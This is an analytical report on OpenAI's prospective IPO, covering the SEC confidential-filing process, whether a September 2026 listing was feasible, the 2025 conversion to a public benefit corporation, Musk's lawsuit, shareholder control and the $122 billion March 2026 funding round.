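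SoftBank's fall on 26 June strengthens the link between its shares and OpenAI's listing. The shares rose sharply on good news about the listing in May and fell sharply on bad news in June, and the two days had little else in common. If the May gain had been entirely due to Arm and Nvidia, there would be no particular reason for the shares to drop when the listing looked further off. The fall gives little indication of the size of the effect, because some of it was due to a general decline in Asian and European technology shares that day. That decline came partly from price rises at Apple and investors' worries about the cost of AI infrastructure.

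SoftBank's shares have also fallen this far without news about an OpenAI listing. On 20 November, as Asian technology shares followed Wall Street down, they dropped as much as 16.58% during the day, more than in June, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble* (2026). The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic had listed in New York only hours before, and investors may have been reconsidering what OpenAI was worth.

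AI shares fell in October, the same month that OpenAI's revenue turned out to be lower than previously reported. CoreWeave, which depends on customers like OpenAI to pay for years of computing, lost more than a quarter of its value in the week before 19 October, according to one of the headlines that Toolradar (2026) collected. Another headline put the loss at 20% and attributed it to a "multifaceted perfect storm". The revenue news plausibly contributed, because lower revenue makes it harder for OpenAI to pay its suppliers. But Intel had by then fallen 36% from its June peak, so investors were already selling shares in chip and computing companies without close ties to OpenAI.

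## How a confidential filing works, and whether September was possible

The news that moved SoftBank's shares in May and June was mostly about when OpenAI would list. A company must complete an SEC review before it lists, and some of the steps have a minimum length, so OpenAI could not choose any date it liked. The rules and typical waiting times are enough to estimate how realistic September was.

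### The draft and who may submit one

*The JOBS Act and IPO volume* (Dambra, Field and Gustafson, 2015) explains that before 2012, a company had to publish its registration statement before it could sound out investors. Competitors could therefore study its business even if it later withdrew the IPO, as happened with one in five IPOs registered between 1985 and 2000. The Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act of 2012 let companies with less than $1 billion in annual revenue send the SEC a draft and keep it private during the review.

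OpenAI is far too big to qualify under the original size limit for confidential filing, but it could use the procedure because SEC staff opened it to companies of every size in July 2017 (*Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded*, 2017). They widened it again in March 2025, mostly for companies that are already listed. One change also helps companies listing for the first time, which can now start the review earlier by leaving some information about their underwriters out of the first draft (*Corp Fin Enhances Draft Registration Statement Accommodations*, 2025).

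Large companies such as OpenAI get weaker secrecy for their drafts than small ones because they rely on an SEC staff policy, while the JOBS Act protects small companies' drafts by law. The SEC's *Voluntary Submission of Draft Registration Statements* (2024) advises large companies to separately request confidential treatment. If someone then asks for the draft under the Freedom of Information Act, the SEC can refuse under that act's exemption for commercial and financial information.

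The draft has to be nearly complete. It contains the prospectus, which for a company of OpenAI's size includes three years of audited accounts. The company may leave out figures that it reasonably expects not to need by the time it files publicly. Nobody has to sign the draft, and the company doesn't pay the registration fee yet, but it must promise in a cover letter to publish the registration statement and all the earlier drafts at least 15 days before any roadshow.

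### From the first comments to the first trade

SEC staff who specialize in the company's industry read the draft and send comments, which may ask for an explanation, a correction or more disclosure. The company replies in writing and usually sends an amended draft. This repeats until the staff have no more comments. Platt (2026), a law professor at the University of Kansas, told the SEC in a July letter that the first round typically raises 40 to 60 issues and that the staff send four to six letters per IPO. Platt wants the SEC to abolish these reviews or make them optional, which gives him a reason to stress the burden, but he took the numbers from published studies.

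The 15 days begin when the company files publicly. It can do this before the last comment letter arrives, though most companies would want to settle the serious questions privately first. After the 15 days it can start the roadshow. Once it has resolved every comment, it asks the SEC to declare the registration effective, as the SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019) explains. It can't sell shares until the SEC does so. Companies normally set the price the same evening, and trading starts the next day.

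At an SEC roundtable in July 2026, speakers from law firms, an investment bank and the exchanges suggested shortening or dropping the 15-day wait (Lynn, 2026, *SEC Holds Roundtable on Modernizing IPOs and Expanding Access to Public Markets*). Such a change would have come too late for OpenAI. The SEC imposed the same wait when it opened the draft procedure to some issuers of asset-backed securities in September (Deloitte, 2026, *SEC Extends Draft Registration Statement Accommodations to Certain Issuers of Asset-Backed Securities*).

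### What OpenAI could say in the meantime

US law forbids a company to offer its shares to the public before it files a registration statement. A confidential draft doesn't count as a filing, so the ban applies throughout the confidential review. Lawyers call a breach "gun-jumping". Publicity that stirs up interest in the shares can be a breach even if it doesn't mention a price.

Large investors are an exception. In a rule change, the SEC (2019) gave all companies a right that only small ones had before, to ask big institutions such as mutual funds and insurers privately, before or after filing, whether they might buy shares. The company doesn't have to report the conversations. OpenAI could therefore have asked fund managers in June whether they would pay a price that valued it at $1 trillion. If they had said no, it could have postponed the listing without the public hearing why.

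The only announcement OpenAI could make to the general public was a short notice under Rule 135, which it issued on 8 June. The rule, reproduced in the eCFR's *Notice of proposed registered offerings*, lets a company give its name, the type and amount of the securities, the expected timing and a brief statement of how and why it is selling them. The company must also state that the notice is not an offer, and it may not name its underwriters. This is why OpenAI left out Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, even though their roles were already widely reported.

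OpenAI's notice is four sentences long, plus a legal paragraph at the end. OpenAI wrote that it had "recently submitted a confidential S-1" and added, "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it." The other two sentences cover timing and why OpenAI might prefer to stay private for a while. OpenAI could have included the size of the offering or what it wanted the money for, but it didn't.

Neither the remark about leaks nor the comment that some things are easier for a private company is on the rule's list. A notice that goes beyond the list loses its automatic protection, and the SEC could then ask whether it was an illegal offer. That risk seems very small here, because the ban exists to stop companies from drumming up demand and OpenAI was telling investors that they might have to wait.

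By announcing the filing, OpenAI also risked weakening the draft's confidentiality. The SEC warns companies that speaking publicly about an offering may affect whether the agency can withhold the draft from someone who requests it. OpenAI presumably thought that, after the May reports, the filing's existence was no longer much of a secret. The notice did not disclose the company's accounts.

A week earlier, Anthropic had used more conventional wording, saying that its IPO "will depend on market conditions and other factors", according to Morningstar's *OpenAI joins the mega-AI lab IPO race, but timing is uncertain*. Companies use such wording because it reveals little about their plans and complies with the rule.

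OpenAI also published an essay on 8 June, "Built to benefit everyone: our plan", by Altman and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They predicted that AI systems might be doing a significant part of OpenAI's research by March 2028. InvestmentNews called the essay an implicit investor pitch and doubted that the timing was a coincidence. The essay may well have made some readers want the shares, but it would be hard to treat it as an advertisement for stock. OpenAI publishes essays about its plans whether or not it is about to list, and in this one Altman and Pachocki also warned about the dangers of full automation and called for an international body that could slow AI development.

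### A calendar for September

OpenAI had 131 days until the end of September if it submitted its draft on Friday 22 May, as some sites later claimed, and 114 days if it submitted on 8 June, the latest possible date.

The first comment letter was likely to take about a month. In March SEC staff were averaging around 30 days, according to Dunshee (2026), in *Corp Fin’s Disclosure Review Program*, down from about 70 just after the government shutdown of the previous fall. For later letters, Mondaq's *What's the Deal?* gives a target of ten days, which varies considerably in practice. Suppose that OpenAI needed two weeks to answer the first letter and one week for each of the others. With four letters, the low end of Platt's average, the review would have gone roughly like this:

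| Step | Draft submitted 22 May | Draft submitted 8 June |
|---|---|---|
| First SEC letter | 21 June | 8 July |
| OpenAI replies | 5 July | 22 July |
| Second SEC letter | 15 July | 1 August |
| OpenAI replies | 22 July | 8 August |
| Third SEC letter | 1 August | 18 August |
| OpenAI replies | 8 August | 25 August |
| Fourth SEC letter | 18 August | 4 September |
| OpenAI replies | 25 August | 11 September |

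Each later round takes 17 days on these assumptions, the same as the gap between 22 May and 8 June. Filing on 8 June instead of 22 May would have left OpenAI time for one fewer round of comments.

The timing of the final steps is more rigid. For its shares to trade by Wednesday 30 September, OpenAI would have had to set the price by the evening of the 29th. A one-week roadshow would have had to start by 23 September, and a two-week one by the 16th. OpenAI would have needed to file publicly 15 days before the roadshow, which means by 8 September for the short one and by 1 September for the long one.

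OpenAI could not have gone public much earlier either, because many fund managers are away in the second half of August and banks usually delay large IPOs until after Labor Day, which fell on 7 September. A roadshow that started on 8 September would have required a public filing by 24 August. OpenAI therefore had about two weeks, from 24 August to 8 September, to publish its prospectus.

A September prospectus would also have had to include OpenAI's results up to 30 June. The SEC does not let a company file or complete an IPO with figures that are too old, or "stale". A company whose financial year ends in December could use its accounts for the first quarter of 2026 until 12 August, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *2026 SEC Filing Deadlines and Staleness Dates for Public Companies* (2026). After that date, SEC staff will not declare a registration effective until the company adds its second-quarter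 results, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *2026 SEC Filing Deadlines* (2025).

Large listed companies had until 10 August to publish those results, a schedule OpenAI had never had to meet. If OpenAI had matched that pace and sent the results to the SEC the same day, the staff might have commented around 20 August and OpenAI might have replied a week later. That would have left time for one round of questions about the new figures before a public filing on 1 September. Any surprise in the second quarter, or a disagreement about how to account for a computing contract, could have used up the remaining days.

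In theory, a draft sent on 22 May could have led to a September listing if the review was ordinary and OpenAI closed its books quickly. If it sent the draft on 8 June, OpenAI would still have been answering the staff's fourth letter when it had to file publicly. It could have done both at once, but it would have risked the staff demanding important changes after investors had begun reading the filing.

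Platt's overall figure makes September look less likely than the table does. He says that staff review adds four or five months to the average IPO, which gives a range from 22 September (four months after 22 May) to 8 November (five months after 8 June). OpenAI's review could have taken longer than average because the company had to explain its control by a nonprofit and its enormous computing contracts. On the other hand, the SEC says that it will consider reasonable requests to speed up a review, and a company of this size would have had experienced lawyers to make them. It is hard to know whether the complexity or the requests would have mattered more.

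Bloomberg's forecast of "sometime in the fall" was much safer than September, because OpenAI could use its June accounts until 12 November. It could have listed up to six weeks after the end of September without preparing accounts for another quarter. OpenAI had filed nothing publicly by 8 September, so a September listing was already impossible when Fortune published Altman's "not 2026" on 12 September.

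### How long SpaceX and Anthropic took

SpaceX published its prospectus on 20 May and began trading 23 days later, on 12 June. The 15-day wait ended on 4 June, which left six working days for the roadshow before trading. This is close to the fastest the rules allow, and SpaceX managed it with what was then the largest IPO in history. At the same pace, OpenAI could have filed publicly on Friday 4 September, the last working day before the Labor Day weekend, and listed by 30 September. The public stage was therefore no great obstacle, but it was doubtful whether OpenAI could finish enough of the confidential stage over the summer.

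Anthropic is a better guide to the whole process, because it announced its draft a week before OpenAI. It listed on 19 November, 171 days after the announcement. If OpenAI had taken as long, a draft submitted on 22 May would have led to a listing on 9 November. Counting from OpenAI's announcement on 8 June gives 26 November, Thanksgiving, when American exchanges are closed. To list by 30 September, OpenAI would have had to be 40 days quicker than Anthropic counting from 22 May, or 57 days quicker counting from 8 June.

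However, Anthropic may not have needed all 171 days. It could have finished the review earlier and waited for a better market. It also listed a week after the June accounts expired, so its prospectus would have needed figures up to the end of September. Axios' *Open SEC doesn't open IPO season* (2025) described companies facing the same deadline after filing before that year's government shutdown. When the shutdown ended, they had to add third-quarter numbers as soon as possible because their June accounts were about to expire.

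### What researchers have found

Most research on confidential filing is about the JOBS Act and small companies. Dambra and colleagues compared IPOs in the United States with those in Australia, Canada, Hong Kong, Japan and the United Kingdom from 2001 to early 2014. American IPOs rose 50% from the two years before the act to the two years after it, while IPOs in the other five markets rose 14%. After allowing for market conditions, they estimated that the act produced 21 extra American IPOs a year, an increase of 25%. About 90% of the companies that could file confidentially did so.

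The researchers think secrecy did more to increase IPOs than the JOBS Act's lighter reporting rules, because the increase was greatest among companies with research to hide. Biotechnology and pharmaceuticals accounted for three-quarters of it. That left about five extra IPOs a year across all other industries, and the researchers were puzzled that technology companies did not respond more. According to Fortune's *Where the JOBS Act Went Wrong* (2017), Susan Chaplinsky of the University of Virginia found no significant increase outside drugs and biotechnology, and the increase in those industries lasted only about two years.

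*Going Public Privately* (Cheng, 2015), a thesis at Emory University, reports a much larger effect. Cheng estimates that confidential filing raised the rate of completed IPOs by 56% among companies that had reached the public stage, and increased IPOs overall by 54%. Sorting could explain part of the first result. If companies with poor prospects now give up before filing publicly, the remaining companies will complete IPOs at a higher rate even if secrecy helped none of them.

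*Going Public Secretly* (Gallagher, 2019) is the study most relevant to OpenAI because it examines the 2017 extension to large companies. Gallagher reviewed the filings of 364 American IPOs from January 2015 to July 2018. Companies too large for the JOBS Act carried out eight IPOs in 2015, nine in 2016 and nine in the first year after the extension. At least one of those last nine had filed publicly before the SEC announced the change. He concluded that the extension had not brought more large companies to the market, but said one year was too short to be sure. Even a real effect would be hard to detect with so few large IPOs.

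Platt says companies that file for an IPO are now twice as likely to withdraw as they were before the JOBS Act. He attributes the increase to companies that pursue an IPO and a sale to a larger company at the same time. Once they have answered the SEC's questions, they can present themselves to buyers as thoroughly checked, and then sell. Hardly anyone could buy OpenAI outright, but a reviewed prospectus might similarly reassure private investors.

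The evidence on price is mixed. Chaplinsky found no sign that investors punish companies for filing confidentially. Knowledge at Wharton describes a study in which each business lawsuit before an IPO was associated with 5.9% lower proceeds on average, and argues that secrecy helps because it gives rivals less time to read the filings and sue. Companies that attract lawsuits may differ in other ways, so the suits may not be the whole cause. Platt, citing other studies, says that IPO prices have fallen under the JOBS Act while acquisition prices have risen. This gives little reason to think that OpenAI would have got a better price by filing confidentially, since it was already famous and Musk had sued it long before it filed anything.

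### What OpenAI gained by filing early

OpenAI could still abandon the offering after submitting its draft, because its promise to file publicly 15 days before a roadshow applies only if it holds one. The SEC releases its comment letters only after a registration takes effect, and OpenAI has to publish its drafts only when it files publicly. If it abandoned the offering before filing publicly, the letters and drafts would normally stay private. OpenAI would lose the money it had paid its lawyers and accountants and the time its managers had spent, but it would not have to withdraw a public prospectus in front of its competitors.

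In return, the company can go public faster later. Starting from nothing takes many months, but a company that has already settled the SEC's comments can be trading a little over three weeks after it files publicly, as SpaceX was. That speed is useful when share prices are volatile and a good moment to sell may last only a few weeks.

A company gradually loses this head start if it does not keep its draft up to date. For a listing in 2027, OpenAI could use its accounts to the end of September 2026 only until 16 February. After that it would need audited results for the whole of 2026, which it could use until 14 May. The staff may have new questions about the updated figures, or about any large deal that OpenAI signs in the meantime.

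Waiting also lets OpenAI learn from Anthropic. Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook told Axios in June that if Anthropic disclosed its details first, OpenAI could study them and adjust its own approach. Anthropic's prospectus is now public, and its correspondence with the SEC will follow. The SEC may release those letters from mid-December, 20 business days after the registration took effect, but in March it was about five months behind, according to Dunshee. OpenAI may have to wait until spring to read what SEC staff asked Anthropic.

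## From nonprofit to a company that can sell shares

For most of its history, OpenAI had no shares suitable for sale to the public. That changed on 28 October 2025, about seven months before the reports of a filing. Musk's lawsuit, which asked a court to reverse the change, failed two days before those reports.

### A nonprofit, then a company with capped returns

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses humans at many tasks, benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit has no owners, so it can't sell stock or pay out profits. OpenAI relied on donations, including $38 million that Elon Musk gave over several years. By 2017 the founders had decided they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against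 OpenAI* (2026). Musk wanted control, the others disagreed, and he left the board in 2018.

In 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit arm, which the nonprofit controlled. Investors could earn a return, but only up to a cap. For example, someone who invested $10 million with a cap of 20 times could receive at most $200 million, and any profit above that would go to the nonprofit. If AGI turned out to be enormously valuable, most of the money would then serve the public.

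Private investors accepted this structure, and Microsoft alone put in $13 billion by 2023, but a company with these terms would have been awkward to list. Buyers on a stock exchange expect every share of a class to be worth the same and to have no ceiling on its value, and a capped claim becomes less attractive as the payout nears the limit. Microsoft reportedly had a claim on about 49% of the profits, which The Decoder describes as a complication in the later restructuring. OpenAI had also reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, so the company could in theory have built an extremely valuable product and then declined to sell it. No law barred such a company from listing, and partnerships with unusual terms do trade in New York, but most fund managers would have been reluctant to explain this structure to their clients.

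### The conversion of October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that would run the business by itself. The nonprofit would have become a separate charity for health care, education and science, with no more power over the company than any other minority shareholder. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and could have challenged the plan in court. After they intervened, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control.

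The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC. All shareholders own the same type of traditional stock, without caps, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. This was the decisive change for a listing. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the conversion would enable it to raise the capital its mission required.

At closing, the Foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. By December, SoftBank held about 11% of the company, which is included in that 47%. The private round of March 2026 then reduced everyone's percentage. The right-hand column below shows estimated stakes once all the money from that round arrives. Each estimate is the earlier stake multiplied by the ratio of the pre-money to the post-money valuation, plus any new shares.

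| Owner | Late 2025 | After the March 2026 round (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 27% | 23% |
| SoftBank | 11% | 13% |
| Employees and other earlier investors | 36% | 31% |
| Amazon, Nvidia and others, for shares bought in March | – | 11% |

The estimate ignores shares issued to staff in the meantime, but it matches the 13% that SoftBank expected to reach. It also suggests that Barchart's figure of $228 billion for Microsoft's stake in May was too high. That figure is 27% of $852 billion, but Microsoft's share of the enlarged company would be worth about $197 billion.

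The Foundation reportedly held a stake of only about 2% before, but it also had the right to all profits above the caps. It gave up that right in exchange for its larger stake and a warrant, which is a contract to receive more shares later if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by a former OpenAI employee and lawyers at two advocacy groups, points out that outsiders can't judge whether this trade was fair, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the details of the old caps or the number of shares in the warrant.

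### Microsoft's terms

OpenAI also needed a deal with Microsoft for the conversion, and Microsoft's claim on profits became ordinary equity. OpenAI (2025) published the main terms on the day of the conversion, and several matter to anyone buying shares.

Microsoft still receives a share of OpenAI's revenue, and will until a panel of independent experts verifies that OpenAI has achieved AGI, so it gets money before other shareholders see any profit. Previously, OpenAI could declare AGI by itself, and investors had to guess when it might do so and how Microsoft would respond. Microsoft may use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including those built after AGI, and may also pursue AGI without OpenAI. Microsoft is therefore OpenAI's supplier, licensee and competitor as well as its largest shareholder.

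OpenAI gained more freedom to buy computing power when Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, though OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Developers who build on OpenAI's models through its programming interface still had to go through Microsoft's cloud, so Fortune (2025) was only partly right to report that Microsoft had relinquished its cloud exclusivity. A prospectus would have to describe the terms in force when OpenAI lists.

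### What the attorneys general required

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, reviewed the plan for more than a year with the help of the investment bank Moelis. Her office then issued a conditional statement of no objection, rather than a formal approval. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a similar agreement, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

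The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. Its power comes from a special class of stock called Class N, and only the Foundation's own board can decide to give that stock up. The company has the same mission as the Foundation.

The strictest condition is that OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, not the cost to shareholders, when they make decisions about safety and security. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the company from releasing a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but can't sit on the board.

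At the time of the conversion, the other seven Foundation directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. Under the conditions, OpenAI had a year to move one more of them to the Foundation's board alone. That would still leave six of the eight Foundation directors overseeing a board they sit on. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training from the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers on which duties they owe in each role.

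Some of the conditions resemble preparation for a listing. The company's board must have a majority of independent directors, and only independent directors may sit on the audit, pay and nominations committees. Stock exchanges generally require this of listed companies, but they exempt a company from much of it when one holder controls the election of directors, as the Foundation does. California's agreement requires OpenAI to meet these conditions even where an exchange would exempt it.

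The agreement also requires 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change to the mission or a reduction of its own rights. An ordinary IPO is not on that list. Bonta's office could still object if an IPO's terms weakened the Class N shares, and OpenAI would probably want to talk to both offices first anyway.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024, arguing that he had donated on the understanding that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and share its technology openly. His main claim was breach of charitable trust, meaning that OpenAI had used gifts for something other than their agreed purpose. OpenAI replied that he had donated without conditions and had himself supported a for-profit arm. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial. She ruled that Musk could sue even though he had donated through an intermediary, because a stricter rule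 would leave many charitable trusts unenforced (Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*).

Musk was then seeking between $79 billion and $134 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Seeks Up to $134 Billion Damages From OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026). On 7 April, three weeks before the trial, he asked instead that any money go to the nonprofit. He also wanted Altman and Brockman removed and the October 2025 conversion reversed.

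Unwinding the conversion would have prevented an IPO, at least for a while. The ordinary shares that OpenAI meant to register existed only because of the conversion, as did the shares for which investors had just promised $122 billion. Musk's smaller request, that the court keep supervising OpenAI's compliance with its founding commitments, threatened an IPO nearly as much. OpenAI (2026) quoted him in a court filing as saying that the supervision would cover "any future product release, capital raise, or corporate transaction", which would include an IPO.

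A win for Musk would not automatically have led to any of this, because the judge would have chosen the remedy and OpenAI had reasonable arguments against the drastic ones. Both attorneys general had reviewed the conversion, Musk had not tried to stop it when OpenAI announced the final version, and his own expert on nonprofits had testified that his concern was with earlier restructurings. SiliconANGLE wrote that a Musk victory would probably have derailed the IPO. That seems right even if the judge had refused to unwind anything, because an order to pay up to $150 billion into the nonprofit, or a year of argument about one, would have been hard to explain to investors in a prospectus.

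The case was decided on timing rather than on any of these arguments. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their finding was only advisory, but the judge accepted it at once. The jurors concluded that he had known about the conduct he complained of for more than three years before he sued. On the verdict form, they answered only the questions about time limits (The Decoder, 2026).

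They therefore never decided whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust or whether Altman and Brockman had broken it. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* adds that they also left open whether Microsoft had helped with a breach and whether Musk's attempts to hire away OpenAI's staff should have counted against him. The finding does not bind the attorneys general, who can still sue if OpenAI breaks its promises to them.

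Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). His chances look poor because appeals courts rarely overturn factual findings supported by substantial evidence, and the judge said that when Musk knew enough to sue is a question of fact (Fortune, 2026).

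In the same case, Musk also accuses OpenAI and Microsoft of breaking antitrust law, claims the court had set aside for a possible second phase. The judge did not sound receptive in May, when she said the trial had shown "a lot of competition in this particular industry" (Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*). In July, however, she issued an order that may lead to a hearing of the claims, according to Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*. The unresolved claims could slow the appeal, because a losing party usually must wait to appeal until the trial court has dealt with every claim, unless the judge allows an earlier appeal on part of the case. Ninth Circuit appeals often take more than a year, so OpenAI may have to list the case among its risks if it goes public in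 2027.

### How the press shortened the story

Reporters covering the IPO in May and June described the restructuring in a sentence or two. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, summarized it well for the Associated Press, writing that OpenAI had converted itself into a public benefit corporation while remaining "technically under the control of a nonprofit".

The small technology site devtake described the events of 2025 as a conversion "from a nonprofit to a capped-profit structure". That is nearly the opposite of what happened, because OpenAI introduced the caps in 2019 and abolished them in 2025. A prospective investor could conclude from the description that their gains would be capped. The site also dates Musk's suit to February 2024, but he later dropped the state case he filed then and sued in federal court in August.

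Altman attached a for-profit company to OpenAI after Musk left in 2018, as Isaac and Metz report in the New York Times. Earlier in the same article, however, they write that Musk had aimed to unravel the for-profit company that OpenAI "created last year". Read alone, this suggests that OpenAI was purely a charity until 2025 and that Musk sued over the conversion, which came a year after his suit.

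AI Productivity's *Musk Files Ninth Circuit Appeal After OpenAI Case Dismissed on Technicality* reported Musk's appeal as already filed, but its source was a post in which he said he would file one. The notice of appeal that his company xAI filed against OpenAI in the Ninth Circuit in July was in a separate case about trade secrets (MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)).

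### What a buyer of listed shares would own

Someone who buys OpenAI shares after an IPO will own a small part of OpenAI Group PBC but no part of the Foundation. They will have a proportional claim on any dividends and on whatever is left if the company is sold. Unless the terms change, they will have very little say in how the company is run. The table combines the California agreement with the account of OpenAI's corporate charter in Not For Private Gain.

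| Decision | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Appointing directors | The Foundation alone |
| Removing directors | The Foundation at any time; shareholders by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in twelve months |
| Changing the mission | Needs the Foundation's written approval |
| Selling the company or its main assets | Needs the Foundation's written approval |
| Creating new shares that vote on directors | Needs the Foundation's written approval, with some exceptions |
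| Halting the release of a model | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee |

Shareholders can remove directors, but it would be difficult if the Foundation objected. If the Foundation holds 22% of the votes and opposes a removal, more than 85% of the remaining votes must support it. Either Microsoft or SoftBank could block the removal by siding with the Foundation. If shareholders did succeed, the Foundation would choose the replacement. The Foundation could also sell most of its ordinary shares without losing control, because its control depends on the Class N stock.

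Investors have accepted similar terms before. Mark Zuckerberg can outvote all of Meta's other shareholders combined, and they have mostly done well. But most of Zuckerberg's wealth is in Meta's shares, so he loses money when they do. The Foundation's directors have a legal duty to the public, and they have to ignore the share price when they make decisions about safety.

The warrant could also cost shareholders money, but only if OpenAI does extremely well. OpenAI has not published the exact threshold. If the tenfold rise is measured from the share price at the conversion, when the company was worth about $500 billion, shares bought at a $1 trillion valuation would have to rise almost sixfold before the Foundation received anything from the warrant. The price must be that high at the end of the 15 years.

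### What a prospectus would reveal

In an S-1, OpenAI would have to disclose its audited revenue and losses, every shareholder with more than 5%, what Altman and the other top executives own and earn, and any deals between the company and its directors or large shareholders. The Microsoft agreement and the biggest computing contracts would probably appear as exhibits, although companies may black out terms, such as prices, that would help their competitors.

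The listing would also make public some of the documents that critics have asked for. OpenAI could hardly keep the warrant's terms secret, because investors need to know how many shares it could create. But the Safety and Security Committee's rules are in an unpublished board resolution from September 2024, which OpenAI might be able to summarize without publishing the text.

After the listing, OpenAI would have to update its accounts every quarter and announce certain major events, such as a change of chief executive, within days. These rules would not require it to publish how it trains its models, what the safety committee discusses or which releases the committee has delayed. Securities law is concerned with what matters to investors, so OpenAI would have to disclose a safety problem that could seriously hurt the business, but might not have to disclose one that mainly endangers other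 people. California's agreement helps a little by requiring the company to report publicly every year on progress toward its mission, whether or not it is listed.

### Whether a listing would weaken the mission

Critics doubted that the Foundation controlled the business well before the draft S-1. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that this control was "illusory" because he saw no sign that the nonprofit had ever made the business follow its values. Experts and advocates quoted in San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* thought the business could end up making the real decisions. A listing would add to these worries because employees would see the value of their shares change every day, and executives would have to explain a delayed product to analysts within three months.

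Altman's brief removal as chief executive in November 2023 is an obvious counterexample to Weissman's claim. The nonprofit's board had the legal power to dismiss him, but he was back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave and some investors considered suing. OpenAI was then a private company with capped returns, and its documents put the mission ahead of profit, so strong financial pressure doesn't require a stock market listing.

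There are also good arguments for the conversion and the listing. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware welcomed the conversion because it kept a nonprofit in control while giving the company the flexibility to compete (Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025)). A listing would not change the mission-only rule on safety or the powers of the attorneys general. It would give outsiders audited figures to check OpenAI's claims about itself, as Friar argued in April. It would also make it easier for the Foundation to sell shares to fund the $25 billion it has promised for curing diseases and protecting society from the risks of AI.

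A stock market listing would let many more shareholders sue OpenAI's directors. Delaware lets shareholders sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit against the public purpose, but only if they own enough stock. In a private company they need 2% of the shares, which in OpenAI's case would cost about $17 billion. In a listed company, $2 million worth is enough, so thousands of investors could accuse the directors of neglecting either profit or the mission. Few would win, because the law protects directors who are well informed, have no personal stake in the decision and reach a conclusion that a sensible person could defend. Shareholders of listed companies also often sue when the price falls, claiming that executives misled them. The risk of such lawsuits would give OpenAI a reason to be honest about its safety problems, but perhaps also to write down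 less about them.

The greatest danger to the mission probably comes from decisions that nobody classifies as safety decisions. Not For Private Gain gives lobbying as an example. If OpenAI campaigned against a law that would slow its products down, its directors could consider the effect on profits, and the safety committee might have no say. The Foundation also has a financial interest in such cases, because its stake would be worth roughly $220 billion at a $1 trillion valuation and the warrant rewards it further for rapid growth.

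OpenAI's charter promises that if another project that shares its values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. The attorneys general made the new company adopt the charter as its principles, but the promise is not in the certificate of incorporation, where it would be legally binding. Keeping the promise could wipe out much of the value of the shares. Private investors, who are few and mostly very large, might be able to negotiate some compensation from the rival. After a listing, millions of small shareholders would learn of the decision from the news, and the Foundation's directors would know this when they made it.

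## The $122 billion private round of March 2026 and its ties to a listing

Five months after the conversion gave OpenAI ordinary stock to sell, private investors agreed to buy $122 billion of it. This was the largest funding round in Silicon Valley's history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI closes record-breaking $122B funding round that brings its valuation to $852B* (2026). OpenAI announced $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank on 27 February, and added about $12 billion from other investors over the next month. Most of that $12 billion came from financial firms such as Andreessen Horowitz, Abu Dhabi's MGX and T. Rowe Price. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026) listed these three among the leaders of the second stage. Microsoft also invested an amount that OpenAI did not disclose.

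| Investor | Promised | When the money arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $50 billion | $15 billion by 31 March, $13.7 billion in the second quarter, $21.3 billion in July |
| SoftBank | $30 billion | $10 billion each on 1 April, 1 July and 1 October |
| Nvidia | $30 billion | Reportedly in three installments, dates not public |
| Funds and Microsoft | About $9 billion | Probably at closing |
| Individuals, through banks | Over $3 billion | Probably at closing |

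OpenAI called the $122 billion "committed capital", meaning money that investors have promised by contract but may not have paid yet. By the start of April, OpenAI had received $25 billion from Amazon and SoftBank. If Nvidia had also paid the first third of its commitment and the smaller investors had paid in full, OpenAI had received about $47 billion in total, less than 40% of the round. SoftBank and Nvidia were due to pay another $40 billion in later installments. The remaining $35 billion was to come from Amazon on separate terms.

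SoftBank's installments were only weakly tied to a listing. Its contract allowed earlier payment if OpenAI went public, but a September listing would have brought forward only the October installment, by a few weeks at most.

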